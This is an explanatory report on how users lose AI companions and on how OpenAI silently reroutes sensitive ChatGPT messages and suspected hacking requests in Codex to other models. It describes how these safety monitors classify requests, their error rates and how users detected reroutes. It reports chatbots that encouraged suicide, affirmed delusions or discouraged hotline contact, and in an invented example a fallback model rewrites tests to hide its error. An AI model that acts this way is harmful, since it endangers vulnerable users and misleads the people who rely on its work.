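Upgrades can have a similar effect. In another experiment, 302 users each read that their companion was unchanged, that it now understood language much better, or that it could now talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with more than 600 of them. Average mourning was 14 for the unchanged companion, 21 for the language upgrade and 40 for the companion with many partners. Even the language upgrade made the companion seem noticeably less like the original, which fits the #keep4o posts from people who accepted that GPT-5 was more capable but still wanted the old model.

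### Soulmate closes with notice

Soulmate's developer shut the app down permanently, and its users knew beforehand. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure about the loss, what they had decided to do about it and how they were coping. Banks then looked for themes in the answers without fixing categories in advance. The study shows how people understood the closure, but it has no effect sizes and can't be used to estimate how common each reaction was among all Soulmate users.

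Most respondents described a complex emotional and technological loss, which they compared to a death or regarded as an actual death. *“Death” of a Chatbot* reports that some held digital funerals. Others were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works. Many turned to online forums to support one another. Banks worries that people around them may not recognise the loss as real, leaving them in "deep grief with no support".

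Users often discussed the closure with the character and planned for it together. Most coped by recording the character's persona so they could rebuild it on another platform. To do either, they had to know about the closure while the character was still running.

### What the warning changed

Soulmate's notice told users what was about to happen and that it was final, and gave them time to say goodbye and save what they could. Replika's users had neither the information nor the time. For weeks, their companions had the same names and faces but behaved like strangers, and users could not tell whether to wait, complain or leave. *“Death” of a Chatbot* identifies this uncertainty as a cause of prolonged attempts to get the companion back. It recommends that platforms explain what is changing and whether the change is permanent, and offer a deliberate farewell.

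Notice can remove the shock and confusion of losing a companion, but the warning did not prevent grief. Banks's respondents mourned a companion they had known they would lose, and #keep4o posts likewise peaked around a retirement that OpenAI had announced.

Two apps are not enough to establish that Soulmate's users suffered less. Replika's characters survived in an altered form and many users later got the originals back, whereas Soulmate's vanished, so the apps differed in the severity of the loss as well as in the warning users got. Replika's change also involved sexual rejection, which may cause a different kind of hurt. De Freitas and colleagues counted thousands of public posts, while Banks asked 58 people to describe their experience, and the two studies have no measure in common. None of De Freitas's experiments varied how much warning people got.

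*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises an analysis of 30 disruptions on several companion platforms, based on Reddit posts over time. The findings are consistent with the two cases, and 30 events are a much better basis for advice than two. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling increased immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users got little support with the transition. The lack of support may not have caused the worse reactions, because a company that prepares its users well may also make gentler changes.

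### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, lets users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked intimately with its characters for months. Other families sued over the following year. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. About 10% of its 20 million users were under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

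The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Some were about the content teenagers might see, and others were about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". If long, personal conversations are themselves a risk, a better filter would not be enough.

Users under 18 got 27 days' notice that they would no longer be able to talk to characters, almost twice the notice that GPT-4o's subscribers later got. During that time the company first limited them to two hours of chat a day, and told Fortune (2025) that the limit would "ramp down in the coming weeks". It promised a new under-18 service in which teenagers could make videos, stories and streams with characters. They could also still read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

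Character.AI estimated users' ages from their behaviour, including the type of character they chose, to find minors who had given a false age. PiunikaWeb, citing an employee's Reddit posts, reported that anyone the system judged to be under 18 would move to the restricted version immediately. Adults misidentified as minors could send a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, and would need further proof, such as a government ID, if the selfie was inconclusive. A 16-year-old who had claimed to be 20, and whom the system identified on 26 November, would therefore have missed the gradual phase-out and gone from unlimited chat to none without warning.

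Many others probably kept access. The campaign group ParentsTogether found that the company checked existing children's accounts but did not verify the age of people who opened new adult ones. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns in an undated guide that users can easily enter a false date of birth. The replacement works like a choose-your-own-adventure book with AI-generated images and voices. ParentsTogether objected to it too, because some stories showed cartoon characters in disturbing situations.

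### The danger of the chats and the danger of stopping them

Some of these conversations were probably dangerous. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that shortly after Garcia sued, reporters found many characters devoted to suicide. Some had profiles that promised expertise in prevention but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One discouraged the reporters from contacting a real hotline. Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for families, warned of unhealthy attachments that could interfere with human relationships. It said the characters might help with loneliness but considered the evidence weak. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but that the planned age checks raised questions.

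The children most at risk from the chats may also be most at risk when the chats stop. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned of self-harm or suicide among minors who lost their characters, and asked California to issue a public service announcement. The article describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who became despondent after his mother took away his phone, which cut him off from his chatbot. She later interpreted his despondency as both withdrawal and grief. Character.AI replied that it was going slowly, had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety and had reduced daily chat hours before ending the chats.

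One family's tragedy cannot show how most teenagers would react to losing a chatbot, and confiscating a phone also cuts off friends and entertainment. The studies of Replika and Soulmate do not settle the question either, since their participants were mostly or entirely adults. The professor's warning is still compatible with the ban, because it concerns how to end the chats. The professor asks for parents and counsellors to be ready when the chats end.

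Two remedies that helped adults are unsuitable for minors. Luka could give its users their old companions back, but doing that for minors would restore the risk. Soulmate's users took their characters to other platforms, but a teenager who did the same might end up on an app with weaker safeguards. The remaining options are a gradual reduction, an honest explanation and support from people. Character.AI provided at least the first two. Nobody appears to have published data on how its young users fared afterwards, so it is unknown whether the four-week reduction helped.

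### The policy after Character.AI's bankruptcy

The restriction still appears to be in force in December 2026. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists it in its guide to the app, and Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, described it in November without mentioning any reversal. On 12 October the company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and would wind the service down if no suitable buyer came forward. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under a court's supervision while it sells itself or restructures. The notice also linked to support resources and explained how to export data.

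The planned sale raised a new problem because a buyer might get users' private chats. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that these included conversations from 2.1 million minors' accounts. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer is to keep the platform running with existing users' characters and chat histories, but will not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. A court hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

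Leaving these accounts out protects children's privacy, but the children may lose the old chats and stories that the 2025 policy let them keep. The company did not say in the announcement what will happen to the accounts or whether their users will get a separate warning. Accounts of minors whom the age checks missed would presumably be transferred to the new owner as adult accounts, along with their conversations.

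## ChatGPT's routing of emotional conversations to other models

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching models in ChatGPT for individual messages that its system classified as sensitive, while leaving the chat open. Replika and Character.AI made broader changes, altering or withdrawing their characters for whole groups of users. A ChatGPT subscriber who had picked GPT-4o could get one reply from a different model and the next from GPT-4o again. OpenAI had mentioned the plan in a blog post, but nothing in the app warned users when the switching began, and some discovered it by looking through ChatGPT's technical data.

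### Why OpenAI built it

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months and offered to help him write a note, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Bellan's (2025) *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* links the router to numerous incidents in which ChatGPT models had confirmed users' delusions, and describes the lawsuit as tied to one of them. In late August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy among the problems the company was working on.

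OpenAI first described the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a 2 September post mostly about parental controls and medical advisers. The company said it would soon send "some sensitive conversations", such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI gave a technical reason for this and did not mention the lawsuit. It said it trains its reasoning models to think through its safety rules before they answer, and that in its tests they followed those rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

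### How a message reaches another model

Since the GPT-5 launch, ChatGPT had used a router to send hard questions to a reasoning model. The safety system added a second trigger for switching models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system acts "on a per-message basis" and that any switch away from the default model is temporary.

In a hypothetical example, Tomas is drafting a novel with GPT-4o and mentions that he has been crying since his father's funeral. The router sends that message to GPT-5, which reads the whole chat, offers condolences and suggests that he talk to someone close to him. Tomas then asks for a better opening line for chapter two, and GPT-4o answers. The condolences are now part of the transcript, and GPT-4o treats them as something it wrote earlier.

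In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a Plus subscriber complained of getting stuck on a heavily filtered GPT-5 late in long chats, whatever the topic and whichever model they picked. OpenAI's support staff reportedly called this part of a "safety routing" test, though the subscriber suspected a bug. Another possible explanation is that an emotional passage earlier in a chat keeps triggering the router, which OpenAI wrote considers the context of the conversation.

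On 3 October OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, that it had retrained to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the new version handled sensitive messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and answered faster. From that date the router began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o, or the automatic setting.

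OpenAI has not published the classifier's rules, its error rate or the share of messages it reroutes. Users found a second route, to a model with the internal name "gpt-5-a-t-mini". The Decoder reports that this route was apparently for requests that might be illegal.

### What OpenAI announced and what users found

| Date | Where the information appeared | What triggers a switch | Which model answers |
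|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI's blog | Some sensitive conversations, such as signs of "acute distress" | A reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking |
| 27 September 2025 | Users' posts on X | Unknown | "gpt-5-chat-safety" |
| 28 September 2025 | Turley's post on X | "Sensitive and emotional topics" | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 designed for such topics |
| 3 October 2025 | ChatGPT release notes | Sensitive parts of chats, such as signs of acute distress | GPT-5 Instant, for most choices of model |
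| 14 September 2026 | ChatGPT release notes | "Safety purposes" | Not named |

Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than the blog post had led readers to expect. It could include a break-up, a wedding speech or a flirtatious remark to a chatbot. The two statements do not contradict each other, because OpenAI had offered acute distress only as an example. But it was the only example, so a reader would have pictured someone in a crisis.

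Neither announcement appeared in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI also did not mention the test in its release notes when the test began in late September. The 29 September entry introduces parental controls and a shopping feature, and the router first appears in the 3 October entry, under the heading "Updating GPT-5". A daily user who did not follow OpenAI on X could have noticed the change only from ChatGPT's replies.

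Accounts differ on whether the replies carried a label. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users and that a switch became obvious only if they asked. But a subscriber who posted *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* on OpenAI's forum kept seeing a "GPT-5 used" mark on replies in both the website and the phone app, while the model picker still showed GPT-4o. Both accounts may be accurate if this was the easily missed mark at the "Regenerate" button. The subscriber suspected an undisclosed substitution or a labelling error and asked OpenAI to explain the cause.

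### The messages in Lex's logs

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user called Lex (2025), provides the most detailed outside evidence about what triggers the switch. Lex chatted with GPT-5 on its automatic setting, addressing it as a persona named Nexus, and collected 48 exchanges along with the technical data attached to the replies. One field showed that automatic switching was on, another that the switcher had taken effect, and a third that the answer came from gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex then used a language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to help sort the rerouted prompts by what the user seemed to intend.

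The examples in the analysis contain no sign of distress. In one, the user tells the persona, "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus." In another, the user asks how Nexus's opinion differs from that of the underlying language model. Lex gives most weight to a pair of prompts that request the same thing:

- "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5.
- "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model.

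Lex concludes that the router was reacting to affection and to the persona's name, because the task was the same in both prompts. That may be right, but the two prompts are weak evidence for it. The second adds praise, a name and the word "now", and any of these could have changed the routing. Lex seems to have found the pair in the logs, so the preceding messages probably differed too, and the router could have reacted to those if it uses context. A proper test would compare prompts that differ in only one element, sending each many times from the same point in the same chat, and repeat this on several accounts.

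If the technical data are genuine, a few cheerful messages that went to the safety model are enough to show that the trigger was not limited to acute distress, even though the set of logs is small and self-selected. The logs cannot show how often this happened to other people. All 48 exchanges came from one tester's conversations with a persona, the kind of chat most likely to trigger a filter for emotional reliance, and Lex does not say how many of them the router switched. Lex's broadest claim, that any emotional or persona-based prompt triggers the router, would need a much wider sample.

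The logs also do not show what OpenAI intended. Lex describes the classifier as poorly tuned, but also calls the routing a deliberate attempt to police relationships with the chatbot. If OpenAI wanted to detect only crises, it needed a more accurate classifier, but if it also wanted to reroute affectionate talk, the classifier was working and the September blog post had described it badly. Turley's statement fits the second explanation better, though it does not rule out the first.

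### How a user can check which model answered

Turley said that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked", and OpenAI repeated this in October. But the router treats each message separately, so the question "Which model are you?" may go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply the user is asking about. Even an accurate answer would then identify the wrong model. The model can also answer accurately only if OpenAI's software gives it the correct name.

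A user can instead look at the label on the reply, usually near the button for trying again. For a fuller record, the user can request an export of their ChatGPT data and open the conversation file. In that file, the field "default_model_slug" appears to hold the slug, or short internal name, of the model the user selected, and "resolved_model_slug" appears to hold the slug of the model that answered. People with some technical knowledge can also save the traffic between their browser and ChatGPT and look for the model's name there.

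A dispute in spring 2026 shows how these checks can disagree. In LyraHalewick's forum thread *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a translator who had selected GPT-5.5 Thinking noticed on 29 April that the style of the replies had changed. The website's label showed GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the exported data, the default field had GPT-5.5 and the resolved field had GPT-5.4 for every message. Choosing the model again, starting new chats and changing devices made no difference.

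A second user in the thread saw the same label on the website, but the Android app showed GPT-5.5 for the same message. This user also asked the model for its name at least 20 times, and it always gave the name of the model selected in the picker. GPT-5.5 may have been answering all along while the website showed the wrong label, or GPT-5.4 may have been answering and repeating a name from its instructions. LyraHalewick considered the export decisive, but the label and the export are not independent evidence if they draw on the same faulty record. After more than two weeks, both users found that the website showed GPT-5.5 again. Nobody from OpenAI gave a cause in the thread.

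This was probably not safety routing, because it affected every message, including those in new chats. In *Issue*, a later thread, other subscribers reported that requests for GPT-5.6 models went to GPT-5.5-mini, a much smaller model, and cited a debugging panel and saved network traffic as evidence. OpenAI did not confirm those reports in that thread either.

### Whether OpenAI's distress figures measure the router

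On 27 October 2025, a month after the routing began, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that ChatGPT now gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about mental health. Most of these figures measure the effect of retraining GPT-5 Instant, not the effect of the routing.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant on deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI used another language model to judge whether each reply broke its policies. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% in the test on delusions, psychosis and mania, and from 51% to 98% in the test on emotional reliance. No router was involved, because the tests compared two versions of one model.

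The figures from real use are only slightly more informative about routing. OpenAI credits the new model with a 65% drop in poor responses about severe mental health symptoms and a drop of about 80% for emotional reliance. It attributes a 65% drop for suicide and self-harm to both the model and "additional safeguards." Those safeguards may include the router, but OpenAI does not report their effect separately.

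The best evidence for the router is a comparison that OpenAI made for another purpose. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated replies from the new GPT-5 and from GPT-4o to difficult conversations, and found 39% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 on severe symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. When the router switched a GPT-4o subscriber in a crisis after October, it replaced GPT-4o with this new GPT-5. The switch therefore probably improved the reply, though pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The ratings don't measure how often the router caught such messages, or how people in distress reacted when the tone changed mid-conversation.

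### The cost of a false alarm

Many subscribers found the system patronising. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield compares their position to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house with no children. One subscriber complained that the model picker was now "basically UI theater". The Decoder reports that critics thought OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

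Nield also accepts that OpenAI has a responsibility to vulnerable users, and adults can be vulnerable too. Someone who is losing touch with reality may be badly placed to judge which model is good for them. A healthy adult whom the router wrongly flags gets a more cautious reply than they wanted, but without a router, someone may die if the model they chose misses a crisis. On this reasoning, OpenAI should accept many false alarms.

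Even with an accurate classifier, most switches could be mistakes, because the messages it looks for are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 50 in every 100,000. If a classifier caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would correctly reroute 45 messages and wrongly reroute about 1,000, so about 96% of the switches would be mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would wrongly reroute about 100, or just over two thirds of the switches. These classifier rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI acknowledges the general problem in a footnote about its own measurements and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

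Even an accurate router would be expected to draw complaints from people who were nowhere near a crisis, so these complaints do not show that OpenAI should switch it off. But they do make it important to limit the burden of a false alarm on the user, and OpenAI increased that burden by giving no explanation and no way to turn the system off.

Protecting children has also become a weaker reason for rerouting adults. According to its release notes, OpenAI began estimating in January 2026 which accounts belong to people under 18, and adults can correct a mistake with a selfie. If the estimates are good, OpenAI can now apply stricter rules to teenagers without applying them to everyone.

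### Paying for a choice and losing it

Subscribers had won GPT-4o back only a few weeks before the test began. Rerouting took it away again at emotional moments, which was when some of them had wanted it. Lex argues that when OpenAI silently switched models, it supplied a different product from the one users had selected, which could be a deceptive trade practice under laws such as Australia's consumer law.

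OpenAI can answer that it announced the override in advance and that subscribers still got their chosen model for other messages. It also has good reason not to let customers buy an exemption from a safety measure. These are reasons for switching models, but not for failing to tell users when it happened. A line under the reply such as "GPT-5 answered this message because it touched on a sensitive topic" would have left the safeguard in place. A person in distress might read such a line as an accusation, but OpenAI did not make that argument in its announcements, and a neutral link to an explanation would largely avoid the problem.

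### When the tone changes in a difficult moment

A switch could also hurt the people it is meant to help. Someone who confides in a familiar chatbot and gets a stiff reply with a hotline number may feel rejected and decide not to confide again. Lex argues that because OpenAI justified the router by citing acute distress, it implicitly labels everyone the system reroutes as a possible crisis case.

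De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with imagined companions that turned cold gives this worry some indirect support. But those companions rejected the user's company without giving a reason, while a rerouted ChatGPT user gets a single reply that is meant to be caring. OpenAI trained the October model to use language that "feels supportive and grounding". In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user prefers talking to AI over people, and the model thanks them and says it is glad they enjoy the chats before encouraging them to spend time with people too.

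Keeman and Keeman found that newer models score as highly for empathy as GPT-4o, but each of their scripts used one model throughout, so they did not test a switch mid-conversation. A reply that seems kind on its own may seem cold after 40 messages in a different voice. OpenAI could test this by asking rerouted users how they felt about the reply and checking whether they continued the conversation or sought help. It has published no such results, so the claim that rerouting makes distressed people feel rejected remains plausible but untested.

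### Routing under the GPT-6 models

On 14 September 2026 OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from its fast model to a reasoning model for hard questions. According to the release note, ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". Subscribers therefore gained control over how long the model reasons, but not over whether ChatGPT switches models for safety.

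GPT-6 came to ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 7 October. Later that month, OpenAI's help article for the model picker, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still contained a sentence about automatic switching for safety. By late November, OpenAI had removed that sentence and the rest of its paragraph, which covered when the fast model does and does not switch. OpenAI gave no explanation. The removal of the whole paragraph looks more like editing than a change of policy, and the company has not announced an end to the routing. But as of December 2026, the article does not mention it, and says that selecting GPT-5.6 Sol "keeps your conversation on GPT-5.6", with no exception for safety.

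The same article is much more specific about usage limits than about safety switches. A subscriber on the $200 plan who runs out of GPT-6 Pro is moved to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort, and ChatGPT shows when the allowance resets, if that information is available. Neither version of the article specifies what triggers a safety switch, which model takes over or whether the user is notified.

It is also unclear how much difference the router still makes. In 2025 it moved people away from GPT-4o, which clinicians had rated as clearly worse in a crisis, but GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT. OpenAI now tests how each new default model handles distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the October release, has two sections on mental health tests. For the previous generation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than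 its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. OpenAI runs its policy tests without the surrounding safeguards, so that the model has to meet the standard on its own. This is a sensible way to test a model, but these tests don't measure the router's effect either.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. These are short notes about signs of suicide risk or violence that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to another for a limited time. A question that looks harmless may get a guarded answer because of something the user wrote in an earlier chat. OpenAI compared ordinary conversations with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference. It did not say whether a summary can also trigger a switch to another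 model, or whether users can see the notes about them.

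## Codex's rerouting of suspected cyber misuse

OpenAI began rerouting some requests in Codex, its coding agent, five months after it began rerouting emotional conversations in ChatGPT. Codex reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes for hours without supervision. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, automated monitors began sending requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, if they resembled hacking. For about the first twelve days, most versions of Codex did not tell users when this happened.

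### Why this model got extra safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its internal policy on when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. It rates a model's cybersecurity capability as "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. A model could do this by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting important software flaws on its own.

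According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, and it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately, while OpenAI delayed full access for developers.

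GPT-5.2 may not have been a much safer substitute. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 72% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100% and 80%. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models in different software.

### What the monitor flagged

The monitor worked in two stages. A fast classifier checked whether a prompt or reply concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower reasoning model classified it as harmful, as with credential theft, or "dual-use", meaning useful to attackers and defenders alike. OpenAI allowed low-risk dual-use work for everyone but monitored the high-risk kind, such as large-scale scanning for weaknesses.

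A user's intent is often impossible to determine from a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them.

OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. On a deliberately difficult test, the reasoning model caught 78% of the risky prompts, but only 37% of the prompts it flagged were risky. It caught 89% of the risky replies, but only 24% of the replies it flagged were risky. These figures do not directly apply to real use, where more cases are clear-cut but far fewer are dangerous.

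OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, that it might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but did not say how many users it had wrongly flagged.

### Rerouted requests, restricted accounts and errors

| Measure | What the user gets | How normal access returns |
|---|---|---|
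| Rerouting of one request | A reply from the fallback model | The next request can go to the chosen model |
| Restriction of an account | No access to the chosen model, so the fallback does the work | In February, the user verified their identity |
| API error | No reply, only the error code "cyber_policy" | A blocked request affects only itself; a suspension of access ends after seven days or a successful appeal |

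In February OpenAI relied on checks of whole accounts, and said it planned to move to checks of single requests "in most cases". When an account is flagged by mistake, its owner can lose access to the model for every project they are working on, rather than getting one weaker answer as they would from a misjudged request.

OpenAI also keeps a running record of each account's risk, with strikes and expert reviews. It can send a warning, restrict access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It calls this "a relatively coarse-grained tool", because some valuable security work is likely to set off the monitor. In the forum thread *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a subscriber complained that the email did not identify the activity behind it, and asked which request had broken which policy.

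OpenAI treated API customers differently. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's rule that customers whose suspicious traffic exceeded a threshold could temporarily lose access, with their requests returning the "cyber_policy" error. An error interrupts the customer's product, but the customer cannot mistake it for an answer from the model they requested.

### Slower work and a line in a log

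On 12 February a subscriber who had used GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt very different. They turned on Codex's detailed logs and found that a completed reply had come from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". They asked on the programmers' forum Hacker News whether others had seen the same thing (*Ask HN*, 2026).

Without the log, the slowdown would have been weak evidence of rerouting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) advertised the model as 25% faster, but another user on OpenAI's forum had found it about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex on launch day and suspected that busy servers were the cause.

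OpenAI had disclosed the policy in the system card, published on launch day, which mentioned "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". But the shorter announcement of Trusted Access warned only that the safeguards might affect people doing security work. A developer who read only that announcement would not have learned that a session might be switched to GPT-5.2.

The help page said that an early test (alpha) version of the command-line program already displayed a message about rerouting, and that every version of Codex would do so "in the next few days". The notices reached ordinary users around 17 February. OpenAI's release notes for version 0.102.0 of the command-line program list a warning about safety downgrades and a "model/rerouted" notification that other apps could display. The desktop app got a similar warning at about the same time. A change to Codex's public code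 (OpenAI, 2026) made the warning depend on the model name in the server's response header, so it works only if that name is correct.

A notice can also alert an attacker that the monitor has reacted. OpenAI evidently considered that risk acceptable, since it was adding notices within two weeks of launch. The delay therefore looks more like unfinished product work than a decision to hide the rerouting from users. OpenAI could have waited to reroute ordinary subscribers until the notices were ready, or at least emailed the owners of restricted accounts.

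### Identity checks as the way back

Restricted users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI launched on the same day as the model. Individuals verified their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, one user complained that paying $2,400 a year was not enough, and described the check as a government ID and a selfie video, handled by the company Persona.

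OpenAI justifies the programme by arguing that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that knowing who its users are lets it restrict attackers without hindering defenders. The arrangement is reasonable for professional network testers, but less so for a programmer whom the monitor flagged by mistake and who had to hand over identity documents to get back a model they were already paying for. OpenAI recognised the problem and said it wanted "very few users" to need the programme.

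Verification did not always end the rerouting. The subscriber who had found GPT-5.2 in the log reported on Hacker News that the rerouting had returned even though they were now verified. This is one person's account, but OpenAI warns approved users on its current troubleshooting page that the system may still block, slow or reroute a request that seems high-risk or too ambiguous.

The requirements have since become stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of trusted access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check, turn on Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Existing members had until 1 October to meet the account-security requirements. Individuals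 cannot apply for Red, which, with a few exceptions, OpenAI reserves for approved organisations.

Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum user reported that Daybreak Blue stopped working on 19 August and that the verification page then displayed a message that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI acknowledges that it removed access from some Blue accounts because of a fault in its verification process, and apologises. But those users must apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval, and support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

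### The rules for GPT-6 Cyber and other current models

OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, as users discuss in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. Rerouting continues with newer models, and OpenAI now lists a message about the fallback model among the notices a user may see. How much security work a model will do depends on the customer's level of approval, as this selection from OpenAI's overview of Daybreak shows.

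| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for the model |

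A security researcher who works alone can therefore pass every check open to individuals and still be subject to the standard safeguards on the newest general models. Approval also has no effect until someone turns on Daybreak for the request.

GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions because OpenAI rates its cybersecurity capability as Critical, the level above High. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits it to Red organisations with separate approval for that model. To use it through the API, the organisation must enable Red for a specific project and select both the model and the Red setting in the request. It must also register an IP allowlist of up to 50 network addresses or ranges, and OpenAI accepts requests only from those.

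The error rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* apply in addition to these conditions. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access. If the organisation labels each request with an identifier for the person who made it, OpenAI can instead suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. For GPT-6 Cyber, that person would normally be a member of staff, because OpenAI does not let organisations use Daybreak in products for outside customers.

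OpenAI runs an additional check on each request from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. That check can return the "cyber_policy" error partway through a reply, so their software may receive the start of an answer before the rest is blocked.

### Why a silent switch costs more in agent work

In an ordinary chat, the user reads each reply before sending the next message and can discard a poor one. An agent makes a decision, writes code that depends on it, and bases its next decision on that code.

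In an invented example, Marek asks Codex to merge the booking systems of two clinics overnight. At one in the morning, the monitor mistakes the agent's work on the login code for an attack and switches to GPT-5.2. The weaker model treats appointment times in both systems as local, although one uses Greenwich time. It converts the records and rewrites the tests to match. Ten minutes later GPT-5.3-Codex returns, reads the transcript, treats the error as its own earlier decision and builds on it until morning. All the tests pass, and Marek learns of the mistake when patients arrive an hour early. With a notice of the switch, he would have known which ten minutes of work to check first, though the mistake would still have happened.

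Long tasks make such a mistake harder to trace. When a transcript grows too long, Codex condenses the older parts and might keep the decision about local time but lose the reasoning behind it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours.

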